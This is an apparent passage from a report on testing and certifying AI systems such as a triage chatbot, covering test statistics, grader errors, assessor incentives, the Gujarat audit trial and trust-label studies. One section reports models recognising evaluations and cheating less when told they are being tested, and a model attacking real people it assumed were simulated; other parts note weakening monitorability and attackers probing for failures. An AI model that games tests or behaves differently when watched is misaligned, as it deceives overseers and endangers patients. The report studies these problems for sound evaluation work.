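An observer can avoid this limit only by starting with a strong belief about the system's reliability. In one example from Littlewood and Strigini, someone requires a median of a million hours before the first failure but will test for only a thousand. That person more or less has to believe in the million-hour median before the test starts, so the test adds almost nothing. Littlewood and Strigini preferred this Bayesian treatment to confidence levels, but found that the two approaches usually agree to within a factor of ten.

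Debugging improves reliability more and more slowly, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In test data from one command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

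According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level. The standard also recognises that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate very high reliability.

Testing can still be useful for a triage chatbot. Littlewood and Strigini point out that where people already fail often, as in some surgery, even a moderately dependable machine could reduce the risk. If the hospital's current telephone line misses one emergency in 50, it takes a few hundred cases to show that the chatbot misses fewer. Testing is harder to rely on when a vendor wants to claim a failure rate of one in a million, or when millions of people use the product and even a rate of one in 10,000 means hundreds of injuries.

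### Whether the cases stand for real use

All of these figures assume that the test cases resemble the inputs the chatbot will receive in use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability can only be defined for a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another.

Suppose the chatbot misses 0.1% of heart attacks that patients describe in the textbook way and 2% of those that they describe as tiredness or indigestion. If unusual descriptions make up 5% of the test, the overall failure rate is:

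0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2% = 0.195%

If they make up 30% of the hospital's real cases, the failure rate there is 0.67%, more than three times as high, even though the assessor counted correctly and the chatbot did not change. Assessors can address this by reporting a separate rate for each group of patients, so that a hospital can weight the rates by its own patient mix, but they then need a few hundred or a few thousand cases for every group.

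The cases also have to be independent. It is tempting to write 300 patient stories and have a language model reword each of them ten times, which gives about 3,000 cases for the price of 300. A chatbot that misunderstands a story will often misunderstand the rewordings too. Survey statisticians use a rough correction for this, in which m is the number of versions of each story and ρ is the correlation between the results for two versions of the same story:

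effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If each test case appears in ten versions and the results across versions have a correlation of 0.5, 2,995 cases provide about as much evidence as 545 independent ones. A perfect score then rules out failure rates above about one in 180, rather than above one in 1,000.

The assessor also cannot fill the gaps in testing by assuming that a chatbot which handles two similar cases will handle anything between them. Engineers can often reason this way about a bridge, because a beam that holds ten tonnes also holds nine. Littlewood and Strigini say that engineers cannot assume this about software, because it fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events. That seems at least as true of a chatbot, which may change its advice when a patient adds an irrelevant detail.

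### Errors in grading

Someone has to decide whether each answer was right. Physicians are expensive, so an assessor with thousands of answers will probably want to use a language model, which will grade some of them incorrectly.

Suppose the chatbot's true failure rate is 1%. The grader catches 90% of the failures, but it also wrongly flags 2% of the good answers. The assessor will see a failure rate of:

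0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0288

The reported rate is 2.88%, nearly three times the true one, and more than two thirds of the supposed failures are false alarms. If the assessor knows the grader's error rates, the true rate can be recovered with a formula that epidemiologists also use for imperfect medical tests:

p = (r − f) / (s − f)

Here r is the reported failure rate, s is the share of real failures the grader catches, and f is the share of good answers it wrongly flags. In the example, (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) gives 0.01, the true failure rate.

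When failures are rare, a small error in f can greatly change the corrected failure rate. An assessor who thinks f is 2% would calculate a true rate of 1% from a reported rate of 2.88%. The true rate would be about 1.6% if f is really 1.5%, and about 0.4% if f is really 2.5%. Measuring f to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 good answers that physicians have already checked, which uses up much of the money the automatic grader was meant to save.

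False alarms also make the zero-failure rule unworkable, because this grader would flag about 60 of 2,995 answers from a perfect chatbot. It would be better for physicians to check every flagged answer, which in the example means 86 answers instead of 2,995. They should also check a random sample of the answers that passed, because failures the grader missed would otherwise go undetected.

If the grader missed 10% of failures at random, the assessor could compensate by testing about 11% more cases. But its misses may not be random. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which different teams wrote separate versions of the same program, in the hope that the versions would fail on different inputs. The versions failed together more often than chance would predict, partly because some inputs are harder. A language model that grades another language model is likely to fail on the same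 cases as the model it grades, and to pass the wrong answers that sound most convincing.

### Changes after the test

Littlewood and Strigini noted that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse it makes the program, yet most mathematical models of debugging assumed that repairs always work. They thought the only way to regain confidence after a repair was to run the program for a long time without a failure. On this view, a vendor that retrains its chatbot to recognise sepsis has to show that the chatbot still recognises strokes.

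Repeating the full test after each update is expensive, so regular retesting schemes usually use a smaller set of cases, which reliably detects only large changes. If an update raises the failure rate from one in 1,000 to one in 100, a retest on 299 cases has a 95% chance of showing at least one failure. If the update doubles the rate to two in 1,000, the chance is 45%, compared with 26% if nothing has changed. If the retest showed a failure, the hospital could not tell whether the chatbot had become worse or the failure was due to chance.

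The hospital also needs to know that it is using the version that passed. This is fairly easy to check if it runs the chatbot on its own computers. The assessor calculates a cryptographic hash of the tested files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, and the hospital checks that its own copy gives the same code. The hash has to cover the model, the vendor's instructions to it, and any medical reference data, since a change to any of these can change the advice.

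Most buyers use such products over the internet, and the files stay with the vendor. The hospital can send a few of the original test cases from time to time and compare the answers, but this again catches only large changes. Otherwise the hospital depends on what the vendor tells it or on an assessor with access to the vendor's servers.

Even if nobody modifies the chatbot, its patients may change. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that even a flawless test before release captures only a single moment, because people change how they use a system and find uses that nobody foresaw. A chatbot tested before a new epidemic, for example, was not tested on the disease that many patients have a year later.

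### Models that recognise a test

Testing also assumes that the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. This is a safe assumption for most software unless someone has programmed it to cheat. But advanced AI models can recognise a test from the wording of a task or from details that look artificial, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests advanced models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from the American company Anthropic, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model acts as its developers intend, for example by not cheating or causing harm when it has the chance.

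The 96% figure undermines the assumption that the model mistook the test for real work. But although the model considered the possibility that it was being tested, it may not have concluded each time that it was, and it may not have behaved any better as a result. The figure also doesn't show how often the model has the same thought in ordinary use. If that rate were also 96%, the thought would not distinguish tests from real work, and the test results might carry over quite well.

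*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes noticing a test from acting on it. It discusses Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2, in which investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity. In 43% of the audit transcripts, they found evidence that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model look better or worse.

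In a small experiment, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) measured the difference for a related model, Anthropic's Fable 5.2. peralice gave the model a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, then repeated it with an added sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. The earlier Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

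If an assessor had told Fable 5.2 that it was being tested, the measured cheating rate would have been about a fifth of the 34% measured without the announcement. Even 34% may understate cheating in real use, because the model may have suspected a test anyway. peralice calls the work very tentative. It took only a couple of days and compared a single change to one task, so the exact ratio is unreliable. The direction of the effect is more believable, because Fable 5.2 also cheated far less than Opus 5.5 across a set of such traps but, as far as peralice could tell, about as much as Opus 5.5 on work that did not look like a trap.

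Running more test cases doesn't solve this problem. A million cases without a failure establish a low failure rate under test, but they are weak evidence of the rate patients will face if the model behaves differently outside tests. The assessor could instead disguise test cases as ordinary work, or replay real conversations with the patients' details removed, and then vary the clues that it is a test to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

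Bad behaviour in a test is informative even when the model thinks the situation isn't real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an AISI test in which an earlier Anthropic model tried to attack real people outside the test. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The paper recommends that evaluators count such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model believed nothing was real. A model that misjudges what is real during a test could make the same mistake in real use. When a model suspects it is being tested, an assessor should therefore trust a fail more than a pass.

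The worry that a model will behave better under assessment than in use is smaller for the triage chatbot than for an AI agent that handles money. The agent could gain something by behaving well for the assessor, but it is hard to see why a chatbot would recognise a heart attack only when it detected signs of a test.

### People who search for failures

The zero-failure rule applies to cases that arrive at random, but an attacker chooses them. Suppose an AI agent at a shop wrongly issues a refund in response to one message in a million. Ordinary customers would hardly ever trigger the fault. An attacker who sends random messages by computer has a 95% chance of finding it within about 3 million attempts, by the same formula the assessor used to decide how many cases to run. An attacker who learns from near misses will probably need far fewer. Once the attacker finds a message that works, they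 can send it every day and post it online for others to use.

Assessors also employ people to attack the system, a practice called red-teaming. If the attacks fail, the assessor can report that a team with certain skills and access did not break the system in, say, two weeks. That is useful to know, but it isn't a failure rate, and a more skilled attacker may break the system much faster.

Even when nobody is attacking a triage chatbot, patients may learn which words get them a same-day appointment, and their messages will then stop resembling the ones in the test.

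### Monitoring after release

Monitoring a product in use solves the problem of unrepresentative cases, because the cases are real. But a hospital that sends 200 emergencies a month through the chatbot would need 15 months without a failure to match a clean test of 2,995 cases. Hospitals could speed this up by pooling their records, but each failure they find means a patient has already received bad advice. They may also miss some failures, since a patient who stays at home on the chatbot's advice and dies there may never appear in the hospital's records.

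Papakonstantinou and colleagues contrast AI with aviation and medicines, which have established systems for reporting accidents and side effects. They find that AI is largely unmonitored after release, and that the United States has no standard, compulsory channel for reporting failures. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be monitored after sale and serious incidents to be reported.

A monitor that reads conversations as they happen could prevent some harm. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that monitoring can detect mistakes and unauthorised actions, then trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review. It also says that many of the techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. If the grader from the earlier example monitored a chatbot that fails in one conversation in 1,000, the grader would raise about 22 false alarms for each real failure it caught, and staff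 might soon stop reading the alarms.

Developers commonly monitor an AI agent by having a second language model review its actions and written reasoning. This works only if the actions and reasoning reveal what the agent is doing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked the properties of advanced models that make such monitoring possible and found that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

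### Structured safety arguments

Several kinds of evidence together can sometimes support a claim that no single test could establish. For example, one of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that the models it covers are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not noticed. (Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.) The report supports this with four claims, which are based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, how these models were trained, and an assessment of how they behave.

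The report's main claim, that the problem is "very unlikely", rests on four supporting claims, each of which is only that the problem is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining weaker claims this way can be sound, but only if they are reasonably independent, and these may share a weakness. If models behave better when they suspect a test, both the experience with earlier models and the assessment of the current ones could be too favourable. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

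Littlewood and Strigini had already examined whether success with earlier products is evidence that a new one will be reliable. If a method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, and the observer had no opinion beforehand, the estimated chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes out of eight, that is 90%, which is encouraging but far from proof. The estimate also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and they knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. They calculated that a good record followed by a long test without failures justifies more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

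By the same arithmetic, a vendor's certified management system can justify a better opinion of the chatbot before the test, but it can't replace millions of missing test cases.

### Formal proof

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, including those an attacker would look for. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years. Claude also found bugs that had long gone undetected.

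Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that proof might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that it could not yet do so for any of them. Proof can now do this for some problems. Even before the recent work with AI, researchers had proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, does exactly what its specification requires.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the new proofs cover 239 small test programs built from the libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes. They show that these programs finish normally, without a crash or a memory error, on a mathematical model of a particular kind of processor and operating system. Within those limits, the result is much stronger than any number of clean tests. It doesn't show that a library calculates the right answer, and a real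 machine could differ from the model.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written for a firm that sells formal verification, explains that a computer-checked proof shows only that a theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions. Someone still has to check that the definitions match the real program and that the theorem says what people wanted. In one example, an AI tool had to translate into formal language the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The tool added the assumption that x was a whole number without flagging it. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

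For the triage chatbot, the hardest part would be stating the theorem. The hospital wants to know that the chatbot never tells someone with a heart attack to stay at home, but nobody has a mathematical definition of every message that a person with a heart attack might type. Proof is more useful for the ordinary code around the model. A vendor could prove that whenever the model labels a conversation as an emergency, the screen shows the ambulance number. This would be useful, but a chatbot that never labelled any conversation as an emergency would also meet the guarantee.

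## How assessors' incentives affect what a certificate is worth

A hospital that sees a certificate on a triage chatbot wants to know how likely the chatbot is to be sound. That probability depends on how many bad chatbots the assessor passes and on which vendors apply for certification. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much each factor matters.

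### How far a pass should raise confidence

Suppose 70% of the chatbots on the market are sound. A strict assessor passes 95% of sound chatbots and 20% of unsound ones. If every vendor applies, then out of 1,000 chatbots the assessor certifies 665 sound ones and 60 unsound ones:

P(sound | certified) = (0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.20) = 0.92

A lenient assessor passes sound chatbots just as often, but also passes 80% of the unsound ones. It certifies 665 sound and 240 unsound chatbots, so the probability that a certified chatbot is sound falls to 73%, only slightly above the 70% the hospital could have assumed without a certificate.

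When certification is voluntary, some vendors won't apply. A vendor with a good name and satisfied customers may not bother, while a vendor that buyers doubt has more to gain from a badge. Suppose 40% of the sound makers and 90% of the unsound makers apply:

| Assessor | Who applies | Certified chatbots that are sound | Uncertified chatbots that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Everyone | 92% | 13% |
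| Lenient | Everyone | 73% | 37% |
| Strict | 40% of sound makers, 90% of unsound | 83% | 64% |
| Lenient | 40% of sound makers, 90% of unsound | 55% | 84% |

In the bottom row, the hospital would do better to pick a chatbot *without* a certificate. Something similar seems to have happened with privacy seals on websites.

The same rule is easier to use with odds:

odds after = odds before × (pass rate if sound / pass rate if unsound) × (application rate if sound / application rate if unsound)

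A certificate is a reason for confidence in a chatbot only if the two ratios multiply to more than 1. For the applicants in the bottom two rows, that requires the assessor to fail more than about 58% of unsound chatbots.

An assessor's strictness also affects which vendors apply. Vendors of unsound chatbots are less likely to pay for a test they expect to fail. If strictness deters enough of them that only 40% apply, the same share as among vendors of sound chatbots, then 92% of the chatbots that pass the strict test are again sound. A reputation for leniency encourages more vendors of unsound chatbots to apply, which lowers that percentage.

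Papakonstantinou and colleagues hope that certification will fix a "market for lemons" in AI. Buyers who cannot tell good systems from bad ones discount every vendor's claims, so a vendor that spends heavily on safety cannot charge more for it. Certification can fix this only if unsound vendors find the certificate hard to get.

A hospital can ask an assessor what share of applicants fail, though it can't look up how often the assessor passes unsound products, because nobody has a list of which products are unsound. In the example, the strict assessor fails 42% of the self-selected applicants and the lenient one fails 12%. The failure rate is only a rough guide, since an assessor may have unusually good applicants, or may let vendors fix faults and pass them on a second attempt.

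### Why assessors become lenient

In most markets the vendor chooses and pays the assessor, and can hire a different one the next year. This can affect the result even without a bribe. Suppose an assessor makes $50,000 a year from a client it expects to keep for five years. Failing the client could cost the assessor $250,000. If being exposed as lenient would cost it $2 million, leniency is still more profitable on average unless the chance of exposure is above one in eight. For a triage chatbot the chance may well be lower than that, because missed emergencies are rare, hospitals don't hear about all of them, and the vendor can blame an update that came after the test.

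*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the companies that build the most advanced models, says that an auditor's fee should not depend on its findings. It adds that this is not enough, because the auditor may still think that future work or access to the company's models depends on a favourable report. Other professions consider a firm's independence threatened when one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of its annual fees. An assessor would need at least seven equally large clients to stay under 15%, which is difficult in a field with so few leading developers.

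An assessor can also please a client while reporting results accurately, for example by agreeing to test the chatbot only on adults who describe textbook symptoms in good English. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a narrow scope lets companies keep their commitments "in form but not in substance". It recommends that auditors choose their own measures and be free to widen an inquiry after it has begun.

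The AI models an assessor uses can compromise its independence, just as money can. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points out that assessors increasingly use the same families of models as the companies they examine, and that models tend to prefer their own outputs. It proposes grading independence from 0 to 3 on three scales: the assessor's incentives, the components it shares with the client, and how strong an adversary its evidence could withstand. The weakest grade limits the overall result, so an assessor with no financial ties to a vendor would still score badly if it let the vendor's own model grade the answers.

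### What holds them back

A certificate from an assessor known to be lenient is worth little to a vendor, so assessors have some reason to protect their reputations. This incentive works best where buyers soon notice a bad product, and it can fail even for a well-known firm. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees.

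Liability can give assessors a reason to be careful if people injured by a bad product can sue whoever certified it. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) cites the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis as a warning. The law shielded the agencies from liability for their errors, and no government body formally oversaw them. With AI, a claimant would also have to show that the assessor was careless rather than unlucky, because an unsound chatbot sometimes passes an honest test.

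Accreditation bodies can withdraw their approval from a careless assessor, but only if they discover the carelessness. If they mostly check procedures and paperwork, an assessor who keeps good records but judges too leniently may run little risk of losing approval.

### Why an honest certifier may still reveal little

Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, modelled a certifier that learns the quality of each seller's product and chooses how much to tell buyers. In a broad class of cases, a certifier with no competitors does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimal standard. Buyers learn very little from this, yet the certifier can keep a large share of the gains from trade.

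A simplified example shows why a certifier can earn more by revealing less. Suppose some chatbots are harmful and the rest have values to a hospital spread evenly between $0 and $100,000. Hospitals pay whatever they expect a chatbot to be worth. If the certifier approves every harmless chatbot and reveals nothing more, hospitals will pay $50,000 for an approved one, the average value. They will pay nothing for an unapproved one, because they assume it is harmful. The certifier can therefore charge each approved vendor almost $50,000. If it published exact values instead, that fee would drive away every vendor whose chatbot was worth less than $50,000, and the certifier would lose half its income. No other fee would bring in more when exact values are published.

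Practice is at least consistent with the theory. According to *Coarse Grades*, certifiers that award a pass or fail, such as Underwriters Laboratory, typically keep the exact test results confidential. America's voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product has met a standard, whereas the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives its actual energy use. These practices also have more innocent explanations, since a badge is easier to read than a table and few companies volunteer to display a mediocre score.

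Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. But certifiers who compete for vendors' business may also compete by being lenient, as the example of the soft assessor suggests.

In Lizzeri's model, quality is fixed, so certification cannot improve a product. *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) notes that once producers can decide how much to invest in quality, a certifier has to reveal something to give them a reason to invest. In Albano and Lizzeri's model of such a case, *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (2001), a certifier gave sellers more reason to provide high quality, but they still provided less than they would have if buyers had known everything. The practical lesson for a hospital is to ask for the error rates behind a certificate, because a vendor that knows buyers will see them has a reason to keep improving after reaching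 the pass mark.

### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark would let AI companies keep choosing and paying their overseers, but only from a list the government controls. (Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies the scheme would cover.) Under their proposal, the government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Every company in the field must then hire one of them. The regulators write detailed rules, run tests and impose penalties. The government audits the results and can suspend or revoke a licence.

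Every regulator has to deliver the same outcome, so they are supposed to compete on cost and efficiency rather than leniency. Hadfield and Clark expect the prospect of profit to attract investment in testing technology that governments would not build themselves. The government's job would also be easier, because it might watch five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and each regulator would have a reason to report a rival that cheated.

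All this depends on whether the government can measure the outcome, as it can with car accidents. Hadfield and Clark's most detailed example is the risk that someone uses an advanced model to make a biological weapon, and nobody can wait for data on such attacks. They would instead have a group of experts judge whether a testing company's work justifies "high confidence" that attackers could not misuse the model. In the early years at least, this comes close to judging the company's methods, and a testing company could compete by doing just enough to satisfy the experts.

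Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that if only two or three companies build a certain kind of AI, they cannot support a competitive market of regulators, that regulators might help their clients to cheat, and that a government might not pay for proper oversight. Hadfield and Clark blame such underfunded oversight for part of what went wrong with Boeing's 737 MAX airliner. *Both eyes open* (2023), which formally models a market of regulators, also considers whether new firms would enter it or existing institutions would divide it among themselves. The idea has nonetheless moved beyond theory. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* describes recent American proposals for "independent verification organizations" that would certify models.

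### The Gujarat experiment

The best test of whether different incentives make assessors more honest comes from factories in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year randomised trial with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state, and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit an environmental audit every year. The plant hires and pays an auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures the plant's air and water pollution, and reports to the regulator. The scheme had good safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to have technical qualifications and renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants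 paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. Doing one properly at a textile plant, the most common type in the trial, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so many auditors evidently were not taking all the measurements.

The trial covered all 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers kept 240 plants on the old system and moved 233, chosen at random, to a new one with four changes:

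- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These were the back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

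Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants on the old system, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare what auditors reported under each system with what the colleges found:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
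| Share of auditors' "within the limit" reports that were true, at most | 66% | 92% |

The bottom row, calculated from the two above it, shows how much more a clean report was worth under the new system. Auditors under the old system passed at least 65% of the readings that broke the limit, which puts them close to the lenient assessor in the chatbot example. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

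Under the old system, false reports clustered just below the limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while back-checks found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. An auditor who is inventing a reading has good reason to choose one that passes but isn't low enough to look suspicious.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported violations more often at the plants under the new one. The improvement therefore did not come only from better firms joining the new system. This result also counts against the view that auditors who work closely with clients are psychologically incapable of impartiality.

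About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the small difference in air pollution could easily be due to chance. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could also be due to chance. Part of the average effect came from a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. Capping the most extreme readings shrank the reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although the researchers give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

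The plants that polluted the most also cut their pollution the most, probably because the regulator mostly reserved its harshest penalties for them. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% for plants less than 50% over the limit. Honest audits therefore put the worst polluters at risk of these penalties, but a plant slightly over the limit could still expect little more than a letter.

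In any given year, roughly a third of the plants submitted no audit. The researchers suspect that especially dirty plants on the old system were avoiding it. A compulsory audit that might lead to closure gives the worst offenders a reason to stay away, whereas in the chatbot example unsound makers rush to apply for a voluntary badge because they need one.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth about $7,300, but call these figures tentative. They caution that the results might fade after two years, for instance if the back-checkers began colluding with the auditors.

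### Which parts could carry over to AI

The trial tested the four changes as one package because 473 plants were too few to give each change to a separate group and still measure its effect reliably. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, a hint that the pay had its own effect, but no control group received the other three changes without it. The changes probably also depend on one another. An auditor could take both the higher fee and a payment from the plant if there were no back-checks, and could still win business through a reputation for leniency if auditors were not assigned at random.

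An AI scheme that copied only one part might therefore achieve little. Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund to which leading AI companies would contribute perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million. The fund would select and pay the assessors, which would remove the worst conflict of interest. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) also favours having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or having a central fund pay it, and wants an oversight board to discipline auditors. Koivula and Tlaie's plan also includes accreditation and the rotation of assessors, but Gujarat had versions of both while auditors were inventing readings. The plan would be much stronger with a routine programme of back-checks, which it lacks.

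Random assignment is harder when few assessors have the necessary skills. An assessor may also need months to understand a complicated system, so changing assessors every year would waste much of that work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for cases like this. A fund could choose at random from the qualified assessors with no ties to the company and keep that assessor for several years.

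Back-checks are easier for software than for factories in one respect, because a second assessor can test an exact copy of the same version, while a factory's pollution changes from day to day. But a small back-check, like a small retest after an update, reliably detects only large differences. Suppose a fund docks an assessor's pay if a back-check on 600 new cases finds three or more missed emergencies. If an assessor reported one miss in 1,000 and the true rate were five in 1,000, the assessor would still have about a 42% chance of avoiding the pay cut.

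A harder problem is deciding what the back-check should measure. In Gujarat, auditors and back-checkers used the same standard procedures to measure the same pollutants, and the law set a limit for each. AI assessors often have no such agreed measures. Repeating the original test can show that the assessor reported the results honestly, but not that the test was a good one. Paying assessors for agreement could make matters worse, since two assessors who use the same flawed set of questions will agree closely. Back-checks would also miss an assessor who reports accurate figures from a test narrow enough to favor the vendor, so someone other than the vendor should set the scope.

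Surprise visits may be worth copying in AI assessment. Plants in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls just for that day. Someone checking an assessor's work could test a chatbot through an ordinary customer account, without telling the vendor, and compare the results with the official assessment.

Even an honest assessor of AI systems would lack the Gujarat regulator's power to shut down a plant. If certification is voluntary, a vendor that fails may keep selling without the certificate, so the fall in pollution is weaker evidence about AI certification than the fall in false reporting.

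The conflict of interest probably exists outside Gujarat too. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. To measure the problem in AI, researchers could build copies of a chatbot with known faults, have vendors pay some assessors and a central pool pay others, and count how many of the faults each group reports.

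## Whether certificates change people's trust: experiments and surveys

Whether patients believe certificates affects how much good a strict assessor does and how much harm a lenient one does. Researchers usually study how people react to certificates by describing an AI system, mentioning a certificate to some participants or at some point in the study, and asking how much people would trust the system. Far fewer have measured whether people follow the system's advice, or whether they follow it when it is wrong.

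### Experiments on stated trust

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) is one of the earliest studies of whether certificates change people's trust in AI. The researchers surveyed 302 people in Switzerland, whose mix of ages and genders matched the census. Each person chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison), then rated their trust in each and their willingness to use it from 0 to 100. The researchers then described the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss certificate that covers security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. Participants rated the same two systems again, assuming both had the label.

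| | Before | After | Rise | Rise as a share of the room left on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | 9.1 | 18% |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 | 8.4 | 18% |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | 6.6 | 20% |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 | 4.6 | 16% |

Scharowski and colleagues conclude that the label had a stronger effect when the stakes were high. But people already rated the low-stakes systems higher, so those ratings had less room to rise. Relative to that room, the effects were about the same size (last column), which makes the conclusion less convincing.

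The study also had no group that rated the systems twice without seeing the label. People who have just read about a label and are then asked for a second rating can guess what the researchers hope to find, so some of the rise in ratings may be due to politeness.

In *Beyond Black Boxes*, De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by showing the label to only some participants. In their first two experiments, participants imagined applying for a job through MyJob, a fictional AI system that decides who gets an interview. The label raised trust in the system's competence by 0.95 points on a seven-point scale in one experiment, with 128 people, and by 2.06 points in the other, with 232. Because the results differed this much with the same scenario and label, neither figure is a reliable guide to the size of the effect.

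The third experiment is better evidence, because its 846 participants roughly matched the UK population for age, gender and ethnicity. Trust in the system's competence averaged 5.06 with the label and 4.27 without it, and intention to use the system averaged 4.04 with the label and 3.40 without. The label raised trust in competence about as much for low-stakes systems such as a music recommender (0.77 points) as for high-stakes ones such as MyJob (0.81 points).

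These figures may still overstate a label's effect in a shop or an app store. Participants in the comparison group had just learned that such labels exist, and then read that the system "has not received a certification label". Some of them probably took this to mean that the system had failed a test.

In the same experiment, labelling one system lowered people's ratings of a competitor without the label. People who had first rated a labelled system gave a second, unlabelled system 3.92 for competence, while people who had not seen the label gave it 4.21. The lower rating is fair if the second system failed an assessment, but its maker may not have applied for one. When certification is voluntary and the assessor is lenient, an uncertified product can even be the better choice.

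Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, tested a label with three levels. Pfeuffer showed 100 people in Germany and Austria pictures of imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a red, yellow or green light showing how well the product met the European Commission's seven criteria for trustworthy AI. Trust, intention to use and the price people would pay all rose from red to green, and advertising slogans had no effect on trust. People rated products without a label about the same as those with a yellow light.

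Pfeuffer assigned the colours at random, so the experiment shows that people will follow a graded label whether or not it is accurate. The systems in the other two studies were also imaginary. Participants had no good and bad systems to tell apart, so there is no way to know whether their extra trust was well placed.

### Experiments in which certificates did little

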